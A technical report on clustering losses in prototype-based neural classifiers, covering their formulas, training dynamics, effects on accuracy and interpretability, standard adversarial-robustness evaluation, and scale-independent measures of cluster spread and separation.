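# Clustering losses in embedding space: effects on accuracy, interpretability and adversarial robustness

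## Embeddings, prototypes and adversarial examples

A neural network that classifies texts or images first turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then assigns a class. All embeddings in a network have the same length, so each one is a point in a shared space, and the distance between two points measures how similarly the network represents the two inputs. Some classifiers compare an input's embedding with prototypes, which are reference points in that space that each stand for a class or a recurring pattern within a class. A clustering loss is an extra term in the training objective that penalises the distance between embeddings and their prototypes. Its weight, λc, sets how much the term counts relative to predicting the correct labels. Researchers add the term mainly to make classifiers easier to explain, and some also hope it will make them more resistant to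 inputs that an attacker has altered. It can reduce accuracy, and in some experiments it has also reduced resistance to such inputs.

### How a prototype-based network classifies a text

A prototype-based network can classify film reviews as positive or negative. An encoder, usually a pretrained language model such as BERT, converts the review into an embedding of several hundred numbers. The network then measures the distance from that embedding to every prototype. A final layer combines the distances into one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) built and tested text classifiers of this form in *Robust Text Classification*.

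Suppose there are two classes, positive and negative, with one prototype each. The prototypes are 4 units apart, and the embedding of "a warm, funny film" falls on the line between them, 1 unit from the positive prototype and 3 from the negative one. The simplest final layer uses the negative of each distance as the score, here −1 and −3. Softmax then gives the positive class a probability of e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or about 0.88. This layer always predicts the class of the nearest prototype. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a special case of its own network.

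In practice, one prototype per class is often too few. Some positive reviews praise the acting and others the jokes, and a single point may represent neither group well. With several prototypes per class, training sets the weights in the final layer, and the distance to each prototype contributes to every class's score. Training also adjusts the prototypes and the encoder.

A prototype is a vector, which means nothing to a human reader, so researchers usually show the training examples closest to it. For one prototype in a classifier of encyclopedia entries, Sourati and colleagues list a US Marine air base on Okinawa and a Turkish seaside resort, both labeled "place". The explanation of a prediction is then that the network placed the input text near particular training texts.

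The rest of this report refers to two geometric quantities, spread and separation. Spread is how far embeddings lie from their prototype or class mean. Separation is how far the prototypes or class means lie from one another. A clustering loss acts directly on spread and affects separation only as a side effect.

### Where prototype classifiers came from

Teuvo Kohonen introduced learning vector quantization in the late 1980s. It had no encoder, so the prototypes lay in the same space as the raw inputs. Training took the labelled samples one at a time and moved the nearest prototype a little towards the sample if their classes matched and away if they didn't. Nova and Estévez (2015) point out in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* that these prototypes are typical members of a class, whereas support vector machines, a rival method, rely on the extreme cases near the boundary.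 The early update rules were heuristics and were sometimes slow or unstable. A later version, generalized learning vector quantization, replaced them with a cost function that compares an input's distance to the nearest right-class prototype with its distance to the nearest wrong-class one. The margin is half the difference between those two distances, which for the film review above is (3 − 1)/2, or 1.

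Distances between raw images don't reliably reflect what the images show, so later researchers compared embeddings instead. The clustering term became prominent through face recognition. A face recogniser has to handle people who were absent from its training data, so it must compare embeddings directly rather than rely on a final layer with one output per known person. Ordinary training kept the known people apart but left each person's embeddings widely scattered. In 2016 Wen, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, added the center loss, a penalty on the distance between each embedding and a running centre for its class. Accuracy rose from 97.37% to 99.28% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, and from 91.1% to 94.9% on a set of YouTube videos. They also warned that without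 the classification loss, every embedding and centre would shrink to zero, making the penalty tiny but the classes indistinguishable.

*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) uses prototypes to learn new classes from a handful of examples. The network averages the embeddings of each class's examples to form its prototype, then classifies new inputs by a softmax over their distances to the prototypes. It needs no separate clustering term, because the classification loss is already lower when an embedding lies closer to its own class's prototype than to the others. Given five new classes and one example of each, the network reached 49.4% accuracy on a benchmark of small photographs, compared with 43.6% for the best earlier method in the paper's comparison.

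Their paper also contains a piece of algebra that bears on robustness. With squared Euclidean distance, the score of class k for an embedding e and prototype c_k is

−‖e − c_k‖² = −e·e + 2c_k·e − c_k·c_k.

The term e·e is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves a linear function of e. A network with one prototype per class therefore separates classes with hyperplanes in embedding space, as an ordinary final layer does. Sourati and colleagues suggest that prototype networks resist noise better because ordinary networks separate classes with hyperplanes. That explanation cannot be right for this simplest kind of prototype network, and any advantage it has must come from where training places the embeddings and prototypes.

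A class mean need not resemble any real input. To make prototypes that a person could look at, Li and colleagues added a decoder that turns each prototype back into an image. One training term pulls every prototype towards at least one training example, so that the decoded image looks realistic. Another term, the clustering loss that Sourati and colleagues later adopted for text, pulls every training example towards at least one prototype. On handwritten digits, with 15 prototypes, the network classified 99.22% of test images correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network. Interpretability barely reduced accuracy in this test, but digits are an easy task and the result is only weak evidence about harder ones.

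ProtoPNet (2019) made each prototype an image patch instead of a whole image. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 related image models, most of them descended from ProtoPNet. *ProtoSemImage* (2026) returns to whole images, using them as templates to classify documents. *MD-ProTector* (2026) uses several prototypes to detect text written by a language model. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) and *Prototype Language Models* (2026) build prototypes into language models. Researchers inspect these prototypes by, for example, looking at the training passages that activate them most.

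### Adversarial examples and how to count them

A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. A model with high clean accuracy can still fail on inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause a mistake, which are called adversarial examples. In the standard formal definition, given in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), an altered version x′ of a natural input x is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies x′ and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a measure of difference and ε is a small limit.

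In the film-review classifier, an attacker might replace "funny" with "amusing". Suppose this moves the embedding along the line to a point 2.2 units from the positive prototype and 1.8 from the negative one. The probability of "positive" drops from 0.88 to 0.40 and the label changes to "negative", although readers would still consider the review positive. Attacks on text also use misspellings and look-alike characters, such as the digit 1 for the letter l.

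Without the limit ε, an attacker could replace the review with a hostile one, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. For images, a common limit is that no pixel may change by more than ε, called an ℓ∞ limit. Text has no equally natural measure, because words are discrete, with nothing halfway between "funny" and "amusing". The change must also preserve the text's meaning, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, stresses in its taxonomy of attacks. Carlini and colleagues give another reason to state the limit: a claim of robustness that does not specify what the attacker may do is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The limit, together with the attacker's goals and knowledge, makes up what security researchers call a threat model.

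Two measures summarise how a model performs under attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked, initially correct inputs that the attack causes the model to misclassify. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, a clean accuracy of 90%, and an attack on those 900 causes it to misclassify 360. The attack success rate is 40% and the robust accuracy is 54%. A second model with a clean accuracy of 80% and an attack success rate of 35% has a robust accuracy of only 52%, even though the attack succeeds less often. A clustering loss that lowers clean accuracy can produce this pattern, so an attack success rate can mislead when reported without clean accuracy.

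### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. For images, this makes the search efficient, because the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and change them in the direction that increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes one such step. Projected gradient descent takes many, bringing the image back inside the limit after each one. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction.

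A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model but can often send it inputs and read the outputs. Some methods use the predicted probabilities, and others need only the predicted label. According to NIST, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and try the resulting inputs on the real target. This often works because an input that fools one model tends to fool others. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights.

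Sourati and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack on text classifiers. "Targeted" attacks search for weaknesses in the model under test, while "static" attacks use a fixed collection of altered texts that fooled other models. This use of "targeted" can mislead, because most of the literature on adversarial examples, including NIST's taxonomy, reserves the word for attacks that aim at one particular wrong class.

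A defence that resists white-box attacks also resists black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold, so Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to assume an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. Even then, a stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, as *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for image classifiers, makes explicit. The measured figure can be much too high. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) recounts a re-test of 49 defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, which found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one defence, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

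The best-known defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It remains the most effective defence in experiments, but it requires a lot of computation, usually lowers clean accuracy and offers no formal guarantee.

### Why tight clusters might help, and why they might not

Clustering losses should make it harder to push an embedding across the decision boundary, because they form tight, well-separated groups. Suppose the two film-review prototypes stay 4 units apart. If embeddings lie up to 1.5 units from their own prototype, one could reach the boundary by moving only 0.5 units. If training shrinks that radius to 0.5, every embedding has to move at least 1.5 units. Tight groups should also be easier to explain, since a prototype's nearest training examples describe a compact group better than a scattered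 one.

The calculation assumes that the prototypes stay where they are. If the clustering term pulls the groups towards each other as it tightens them, the gain shrinks or disappears. The calculation also measures distance in embedding space, while the attacker changes the input. Khan and colleagues stress that an unconstrained encoder can turn an arbitrarily small change in the input into an arbitrarily large change in the embedding, in which case a wide gap between clusters does not prevent an attack. Experiments also cast doubt on a simple link between tighter clustering and robustness. In the text classifiers of Sourati and colleagues, the strongest clustering gave the least robust models.

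Accuracy, explanations and robustness each need a separate check when a clustering loss is added. Khan and colleagues see the last two as connected, because in their view a model that changes its answer after an imperceptible alteration cannot be relying on features that people recognise, and so is not really interpretable. That is a good reason to distrust a fragile model's explanations, but testing one property does not replace testing the other. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same label withstands every attack but provides no useful explanation. Low spread in the embeddings does not establish any of the three properties, since an encoder that sends all inputs to a single point has no spread. Accuracy needs to be measured on unaltered test data, and robustness against a stated attack with a stated limit. Explanations need evidence that the examples shown for a prototype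 account for the predictions it supports.

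## Choosing a clustering term and seeing what it does

Clustering losses differ mainly in which prototype they pull an embedding towards and whether that choice depends on the sample's label. In the formulas below, eᵢ is the embedding of training sample i, yᵢ is its class, N is the number of training samples and pⱼ is the j-th prototype. The total loss is the classification loss plus λc times the clustering term. The classification loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

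### Where each term pulls an embedding

Center loss, which Wen and colleagues introduced for face recognition, pulls each embedding towards the mean of its own class. *Angular Learning* (2019) writes it as

L_center = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − c(yᵢ)‖²,

where c(yᵢ) is the centre of class yᵢ. The class means shift as the encoder learns, and the original method tracks them with small updates from each batch of samples. *Triplet-Center Loss for Multi-View 3D Object Retrieval* (2018) describes those updates as very unstable, which is one reason to train with cross-entropy at the same time. *Learning Deep Convolutional Embeddings for Face Representation* (2017) instead recomputes the means periodically. It also adds the term only after a spell of ordinary training, because early embeddings and their centres mean little. *Anchor-based Nearest Class Mean Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) avoids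 batch updates altogether by giving each class an anchor to aim at.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, allow several prototypes per class and train them by gradient descent together with the encoder. Their prototype loss pulls each embedding towards the nearest prototype of its own class:

L_proto = (1/N) Σᵢ min ‖eᵢ − pⱼ‖², with the minimum over the prototypes of class yᵢ.

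With one prototype per class, this looks like center loss, except that the classification loss also moves the prototypes, because the network classifies by distance to them.

Oscar Li and colleagues, whose digit classifier the previous section described, drop the restriction to the right class:

L_free = (1/N) Σᵢ min ‖eᵢ − pⱼ‖², with the minimum over all prototypes.

This label-free version, which Sourati and colleagues also use, suits a network whose prototypes have no assigned class.

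ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, compares prototypes with patches of an image. The encoder turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patch embeddings z, and the loss has two extra terms:

Cluster cost = (1/N) Σᵢ min ‖z − pⱼ‖², over the patches of image i and the prototypes of class yᵢ.

Separation cost = −(1/N) Σᵢ min ‖z − pⱼ‖², over the patches of image i and the prototypes of all other classes.

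A photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow therefore needs at least one patch close to one of that species' ten prototypes, and no patch close to the prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The cluster cost acts on only one of the 49 patches and does not constrain the spread of the rest.

In *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023), a text classifier built on language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, the pull comes from the other end of the ranking. For each sample, the cohesion term is

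L_coh = (1/K) × (the sum of the K largest values of ‖eᵢ − pⱼ‖² among the prototypes of class yᵢ).

This clustering term pulls a text and the *furthest* prototypes of its class closer together. A separation term pushes away the K nearest prototypes of other classes.

Suppose half of the positive film reviews praise the acting and have embeddings at position 0 on a line, while the other half praise the jokes and have embeddings at position 6. Center loss pulls both groups towards 3, and with enough weight it erases the difference between them. The prototype loss, with one prototype at 0 and another at 6, is already zero and leaves both groups where they are. Cohesion with K = 1 pulls each group towards the other group's prototype. Of the three, only the prototype loss preserves the two patterns that a reader might want to see in an explanation.

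### Pulling prototypes towards samples

Oscar Li and colleagues pair their clustering loss with a reverse term, which pulls each prototype towards its nearest training sample. It averages over the Q prototypes instead of the samples:

L_rev = (1/Q) Σⱼ min ‖pⱼ − eᵢ‖², with the minimum over the training samples.

The reverse term does little to narrow the spread of embeddings. It is zero when every prototype coincides with the embedding of a training sample, even if thousands of other embeddings lie far from any prototype. The clustering loss can also be zero while unused prototypes lie far from every embedding.

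Oscar Li and colleagues removed the terms one at a time from a network that recognises the viewing angle of a car. Without the reverse term, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images. Without the clustering loss, some prototypes were alike and together they did not cover the data. Sourati and colleagues call the reverse term the interpretability loss, but in this experiment the explanations depended on both terms.

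*PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), a propaganda detector, applies the two pulls in separate steps. One pass over the data moves the prototypes towards samples, and the next trains the encoder to move the samples towards the prototypes. ProtoPNet has no reverse term. Instead, it pauses training at intervals and replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from a training image of the same class. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement can lower the correct class's score by only a limited amount if, among other conditions, each prototype moves only a short way. Tight clusters help keep the move short, because a prototype in the middle of one has a real sample close by. The replacement can still do harm, and in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021) found it unsuitable for prototypes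 made of a few words. For those, they used the nearest sample only as an approximate label.

### How hard the term pulls

Suppose training can move a single embedding e freely, the prototype p is fixed, and there is no other loss. The gradient of λc‖e − p‖² is 2λc(e − p), so a gradient step of size η changes e to e − 2ηλc(e − p). Each step multiplies the distance to the prototype by 1 − 2ηλc.

Sourati and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.9 and 10. With η = 0.01, a weight of 0.9 multiplies the distance to the prototype by 0.982 at each step, leaving about 70% of it after twenty steps (0.982²⁰ ≈ 0.70). A weight of 10 multiplies the distance by 0.8 at each step, leaving about 1% (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). Above λc = 100, the factor would be below −1, and each step would overshoot the prototype by more than the last.

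Cross-entropy changes this picture, because it never quite reaches zero and keeps pushing an embedding away from the other class. Put the positive prototype at +2 and the negative one at −2, and let x be the position of a positive review between or beyond them. Suppose that an ordinary final layer gives the positive class a score that exceeds the negative one by x. Cross-entropy then pushes the review to the right with strength 1/(1 + eˣ), where e is here the base of natural logarithms. This is exactly the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class. Beyond the prototype, the clustering term pulls back with strength 2λc(x − 2). The review comes to rest where

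2λc(x − 2) = 1/(1 + eˣ).

| Clustering weight λc | Distance left after 20 steps, clustering term alone | Resting point beyond the prototype, with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.006 |

When the clustering term's weight is zero, the review has no resting point and keeps drifting outwards, ever more slowly. The same happens if the prototype follows the class mean, as in center loss, because the prototype catches up with the reviews, the pull back vanishes, and the whole group moves outwards together. So a clustering term need not draw the classes towards each other, as long as the prototypes can move and the classification loss is strong enough to keep them apart.

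Real training differs from this sketch in two ways. First, an embedding moves only when the encoder's weights change, which moves other embeddings too. Sourati and colleagues also froze all but the last layer of their encoders. Second, many of these networks, including those of Xie and colleagues and Das and colleagues, train with Adam or a close variant. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size, so multiplying the entire loss by ten hardly changes the steps. λc therefore controls the strength of clustering relative to cross-entropy, so the last column of the table is a better guide than the middle one.

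Yang and colleagues trained a digit classifier with two-dimensional embeddings, which they could plot directly. Each class became visibly more compact as they raised the clustering term's weight from 0.001 to 0.1.

### Merged classes

A label-free clustering term can pull a review toward the wrong prototype, against cross-entropy. Suppose the encoder initially puts a positive review at x = −1, closer to the negative prototype. At λc = 0.9, the label-free term pulls it further left with strength 1.8, while cross-entropy pushes it right with strength 0.73. The review settles at about −1.54 and stays misclassified. At the midpoint, the clustering pull is 4λc and the cross-entropy push is 0.5, so the review can cross only if λc is below 0.125. A steeper final layer strengthens the push and raises that threshold. A term that uses labels would have pulled the review to the right from the start.

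Too few prototypes make the problem worse. Sourati and colleagues varied the number of prototypes from 2 to 64 on datasets with two, four and nine classes, so some of their networks had fewer prototypes than classes. If a label-free clustering term were fully minimized with two prototypes, every embedding would lie on one of two points. The final layer gives identical embeddings the same label, so the network could output at most two labels. With nine equally common classes, its accuracy could not exceed 2/9, or 22%. When the clustering term has a moderate weight, cross-entropy prevents total collapse, but the clustering term still pushes the embeddings toward it throughout training.

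Classes can share a prototype without harm. In the digit classifier of Oscar Li and colleagues, one prototype looked like a 2 but also counted as evidence for 7 and 8. Hiding its tail makes a 2 resemble a 7, and joining two of its ends makes it resemble an 8. The network had 15 prototypes for ten digits, so distances to the other prototypes could separate the three classes. The clustering weight was also only 0.05.

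The remedy for merging is to give each class its own prototypes and add a separation term that pushes embeddings away from the prototypes of other classes, as Chen and colleagues and Xie and colleagues do. *Triplet-Center Loss for Multi-View 3D Object Retrieval* applies the same idea to center loss by also increasing the distances between classes. Unlike center loss, triplet-center loss can train a network without cross-entropy.

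The name "separation loss" can mislead here. In Sourati and colleagues' formula, the separation term is the average distance between pairs of prototypes:

L_sep = 2/(Q(Q − 1)) × Σ d(pₖ, pₗ), summed over all pairs of prototypes.

The total loss subtracts λs times this average, which lowers the loss when prototypes are far apart. This term contains no labels or embeddings, so if sports and business articles have both gathered around the same prototype, moving that prototype away from the others does nothing to separate them.

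### Shrinking without tightening

A clustering loss can also fall without any change in how much the classes overlap. Dividing every embedding and prototype by ten shrinks all distances by the same factor, so the clusters overlap exactly as much as before. But the squared distances become a hundred times smaller, and so does the clustering loss. In a network with an ordinary final layer, training can compensate by multiplying that layer's weights by ten, which leaves the predictions and cross-entropy unchanged while the total loss falls. A falling clustering loss is therefore poor evidence of tighter clusters, and the next section covers measures that do not depend on scale.

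Whether a network can take this route depends on the final layer. Yang and colleagues compute the probability of a class directly from distances, as

P(class y) = Σ exp(−γ‖e − pⱼ‖²) over the prototypes of class y, divided by the same sum over all prototypes,

with γ fixed at 1 in their digit experiment. Take the film review from the previous section, 1 unit from the positive prototype and 3 from the negative one. The squared distances are 1 and 9, and the probability of "positive" is 0.9997. Halve all distances and it falls to 0.88, which raises the cross-entropy from about 0.0003 to 0.13. A fixed γ thus makes shrinking expensive. ProtoPNet gets some of the same protection by holding its final-layer weights at 1 and −0.5 while the encoder trains. Friedrich and colleagues penalise large final-layer weights, which makes it costlier to compensate for shrinking.

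Other designs let the network lower the clustering loss by shrinking all the distances. One of Yang and colleagues' alternative classification losses divides the difference between the right-class and wrong-class distances by their sum. This makes its margin easy to set, but the ratio stays the same when all distances shrink, so the loss does not discourage shrinking. The simpler of Das and colleagues' two training procedures normalises the distances before classification but computes the clustering loss from the raw ones, so shrinking lowers the clustering loss with almost no effect on classification. Their full procedure prevents this by normalising the distances in both places.

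The direct way to stop embeddings and prototypes from shrinking towards the origin is to fix their norm by scaling each one to length 1 before measuring distances. The embeddings could still crowd into one small region of the sphere, where every distance is short, so a fixed norm works best alongside a separation term. The digit classifier and ProtoPNet instead restrict embeddings to a box, ending their encoders with a function that keeps every coordinate between 0 and 1. This stops separation terms from pushing points outwards forever, but the embeddings can still shrink.

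### Duplicate prototypes

A network with 20 prototypes may in effect have only a few, because several have ended up in the same place. Das and colleagues looked up the five nearest training sentences for each of their 20 prototypes. If every prototype had represented something different, they would have found 100 distinct sentences, but they found 17. A reader would have seen much the same few examples whichever prototype the network relied on.

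The reverse term lets two prototypes move to the same sample. The nearest-prototype clustering losses discourage this. In the example with acting reviews at 0 and joke reviews at 6, prototypes at 0 and 6 give a loss of zero, while two prototypes at 3 give a loss of 9. This fits the car experiment, where prototypes came out alike without the clustering loss.

The cohesion loss reverses the comparison. With K = 1 and prototypes at 0 and 6, every review is 6 units from the further prototype, so the loss is 36. With both prototypes at 3, it is only 9. In general, for fixed embeddings and any K, the cohesion loss is lowest when all prototypes of a class sit at the class mean. Xie and colleagues present K as a way to keep prototypes diverse. In their experiments, with 500 prototypes for each of two classes, the share of unique prototypes was highest at K = 1 and dropped sharply as K rose to 500,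 while accuracy rose slightly. Diversity was probably highest at K = 1 because each sample then moves only one prototype of its class at a time. A small K slows the drift towards duplicates, but duplicates still give the lowest loss.

A diversity term acts on the distances between prototypes. Sourati and colleagues' separation term is one version, but because it is an average, a single distant prototype can satisfy it. Put three of four prototypes on the same spot and the fourth 30 units away, and the average distance between pairs is 15. Four prototypes that are all 4 units apart score only 4. Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, avoid this by using the smallest distance between any two prototypes, d_min:

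L_div = σ(η(δ − d_min)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, δ is the distance wanted, and η, here a smoothing constant and not a step size, sets how sharply the penalty changes. With both constants at 1, as in their experiments, the penalty is 0.73 for exact duplicates, 0.50 at the wanted distance and 0.12 at three times that distance. Friedrich and colleagues also penalise similarity between prototypes, so that those of one class will represent different sides of it.

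Some prototypes can be useless even when they are kept apart. Hong and colleagues trained a classifier of Amazon reviews with 200 prototypes and found that 92 of them were never the nearest prototype to any sentence in the validation set, while a single prototype was the nearest to more than 40% of sentences. They suspect that once a few prototypes cover the data, the diversity term pushes the rest into empty space. After they removed the rarely used prototypes and retrained the later layers, between 7 and 23 prototypes were enough to keep the original accuracy on their six datasets.

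Das and colleagues instead normalised the distances, which raised the number of distinct sentences from 17 to 88. This also increased the F1 score, averaged over the two classes, from 0.69 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of propaganda cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Counting the distinct nearest examples is a quick way to check a trained network for duplicates and requires no extra training.

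### One prototype per class or several

Extra prototypes often make no difference to accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried one to five prototypes per class on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy stayed between 90.37% and 90.70% and was highest with a single prototype. They suggest that a convolutional network is flexible enough to gather even a varied class around one point.

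That explanation depends on training being able to change the encoder freely. If most of the encoder's layers are frozen, training is less able to bring dissimilar texts in the same class together, so a single prototype may fit the class badly.

Xie and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of prototypes up to about 1,000 and then levelled off. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 result because their final layer receives only the similarities to the prototypes, so ten prototypes would reduce a 1,024-number embedding to ten numbers, whatever the shape of the classes. They also connect the levelling off to the embedding, noting that accuracy stopped improving when the number of prototypes roughly matched the embedding's length. A network that picks the class of the nearest prototype has less to gain from extra prototypes.

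The stronger reason to use several prototypes per class is that they help explain predictions. They can show that a review resembles other positive reviews about acting, rather than only what is typical of positive reviews in general. This requires a clustering term that pulls each embedding towards the nearest prototype of its class, and prototypes that stay distinct.

### Euclidean or cosine distance

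Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. For vectors of length 1, ‖e − p‖² = 2 − 2cos(e, p), so squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance. Choosing between the two therefore means deciding whether to discard length. Friedrich and colleagues regard cosine distance as more robust for text because it discards length, which also rules out the shrinking described above.

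In their 2025 overview of prototype formulations, Maximilian Li and colleagues report a large advantage for cosine on images. They kept the ProtoPNet design and changed only the kind of prototype. Besides the two standard distances, they tested Gaussian prototypes, which learn a width as well as a centre, and the new HyperPG prototypes. A HyperPG prototype has a direction, a preferred cosine similarity to that direction and a tolerance around that similarity, so it can respond to a ring of embeddings on the sphere as well as to a single spot. The test accuracies below are in per cent, and DenseNet121 and ResNet50 are standard image encoders.

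| Prototype type | Bird species (DenseNet121) | Car models (ResNet50) | Flower species (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary classifier) | 75.5 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| Euclidean | 33.6 | 36.2 | 15.0 |
| Gaussian | 45.9 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| Cosine | 68.7 | 79.6 | 85.5 |
| HyperPG | 70.7 | 79.0 | 87.8 |

Extra prototypes per class lowered accuracy for the Euclidean and Gaussian versions but hardly affected the other two. With a vision transformer as the encoder, the Euclidean and Gaussian versions failed to learn at all, while the cosine version reached 69.2% accuracy on the bird dataset. The authors suspect that transformers produce embeddings that already lie close to a sphere.

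The Euclidean figures are probably too pessimistic. Chen and colleagues used Euclidean prototypes on the same bird and car datasets and reported accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks, though they trained on cropped images of the birds. The form of the clustering loss may also have contributed to the low figures. ProtoPNet minimises the squared distance d², whereas the overview's formula maximises a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. At a distance of 4, the gradient has magnitude 8 for the squared form and 0.03 for the similarity form. At a distance of 0.1, the magnitudes are 0.2 and about 20. With the similarity form, an embedding that starts far from every prototype of its class is therefore barely pulled towards them. In the Gaussian and HyperPG versions, training can also lower the clustering loss by adjusting the width of a prototype without moving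 any embedding.

The evidence for text is more limited and suggests a smaller difference. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the two distances and used Euclidean for convenience. Sourati and colleagues judged the earlier literature inconclusive and treated the choice of distance as a hyperparameter.

Changing the distance also changes the effect of a given λc. For two embeddings of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees, the squared Euclidean distance is 100 and the cosine distance is 0.5. A weight of 0.9 therefore adds 90 to the loss with squared Euclidean distance but only 0.45 with cosine distance, so a weight that works for one is a poor guide to the right weight for the other.

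## Measuring the spread around prototypes

The clustering loss can fall without the clusters becoming tighter relative to the gaps between them, so researchers have to measure tightness separately. They first collect the distances in the same way for every model, then divide the spread by the separation.

### Collecting the distances

The distances should come from held-out data, because the clustering loss directly pulls training samples toward their prototypes, and a flexible encoder can bring those samples close without doing the same for new inputs. The network should also be in evaluation mode. Dropout, for example, randomly switches off parts of the network during training and would scatter the embeddings if left on.

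Each sample then needs a prototype to measure its distance to. Using the nearest prototype of any class can make a bad model's clusters look tight. For example, a positive review that lands exactly on the negative prototype has a distance of 0, even though the network has put it in the wrong cluster. Measuring to the nearest prototype of the sample's own class avoids this. Some networks, including those of Sourati and colleagues, train prototypes without assigned classes. In that case, each prototype can be given a class based on the labels of the training samples closest to it.

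The assignment rule and the number of prototypes should stay fixed throughout a comparison. If a class has four samples, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and one prototype at (0, 0), the mean distance to the prototype is 1. Replacing that prototype with two, at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), reduces the mean distance to the nearest one to 0.71, although no embedding has moved. Prototypes in separately trained networks also don't correspond one to one, so results for different values of λc can be compared class by class but not prototype by prototype.

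It is best to save the raw distances, before the network normalises or transforms them, and to note whether they are squared. For instance, the "L2 distance" in Das and colleagues' propaganda detector is squared. Halving a distance divides its square by four, so confusing the two exaggerates or hides a change.

The results should be broken down by class, because classes differ a lot. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs with about the same number of examples in every class. ResNet-50, a standard network, correctly classified every test image in its best class but only 16% in its worst. Classes with low accuracy also had more scattered embeddings. An average over all classes can therefore hide a wide spread in the hardest ones. The number of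 samples assigned to each prototype is also useful, since spread can't be measured for a prototype with no samples.

### Mean distance, standard deviation and variance

Two small classes are enough to compare the common measures. Class A consists of the four samples above, around a prototype at (0, 0). Class B has the same arrangement around a prototype at (4, 0).

The mean distance from a sample to its own prototype is 1 in both classes. This measure is easy to interpret but depends on scale. Halving every coordinate reduces it to 0.5, even though only the size of the picture changes.

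The standard deviation of the distances measures how much they vary. Samples spread all the way round a circle are equally far from its centre, so the standard deviation is 0. Widely spread samples can be at nearly equal distances from the centre, especially in high dimensions. If 768-dimensional embeddings followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, their distances to the centre would average about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Real embeddings are less regular, but a small standard deviation is still no evidence of a tight cluster.

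Within-class variance, the mean squared distance from the samples to their class mean, is 1 for both classes here. Zhu and colleagues use this quantity for each class and point out that the mean squared distance between two random samples of a class is twice as large, which gives a quick check on the code. From (1, 0), the squared distances to the four samples of class A, itself included, are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2.

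The variance still depends on scale, which matters when comparing networks but not when comparing classes within one network. It also doesn't depend on where the prototype is. The mean squared distance to a prototype equals the variance plus the squared distance from the prototype to the class mean. If class A's prototype were at (3, 0), the mean squared distance would be 1 + 9 = 10. A large distance to the prototype can therefore mean that the samples are scattered or that the prototype is off-centre, and the two problems need different fixes.

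With several prototypes per class, the variance has the opposite problem. Suppose the positive reviews that praise the acting lie at −1 and 1 on a line, around a prototype at 0, and those that praise the jokes lie at 5 and 7, around a prototype at 6. The variance around the class mean is 10, of which 9 comes from the gap between the two groups and 1 from the spread around the prototypes. A clustering term that uses the nearest prototype can reduce the 1 but isn't designed to reduce the 9, so someone who reports only the class variance would conclude that the term had barely worked.

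### Dividing by the separation

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, define a measure that does not depend on scale, the class-distance normalised variance. For classes A and B it is

V(A, B) = (Var A + Var B) / (2‖μ_A − μ_B‖²),

where μ_A and μ_B are the class means. In the example this is (1 + 1)/(2 × 16) = 0.0625. Halving every coordinate divides the top and the bottom by four and leaves the ratio at 0.0625. Halving only the distances to the prototypes, with the prototypes still 4 units apart, cuts it to about 0.0156. The mean distance falls from 1 to 0.5 in both cases and cannot tell them apart.

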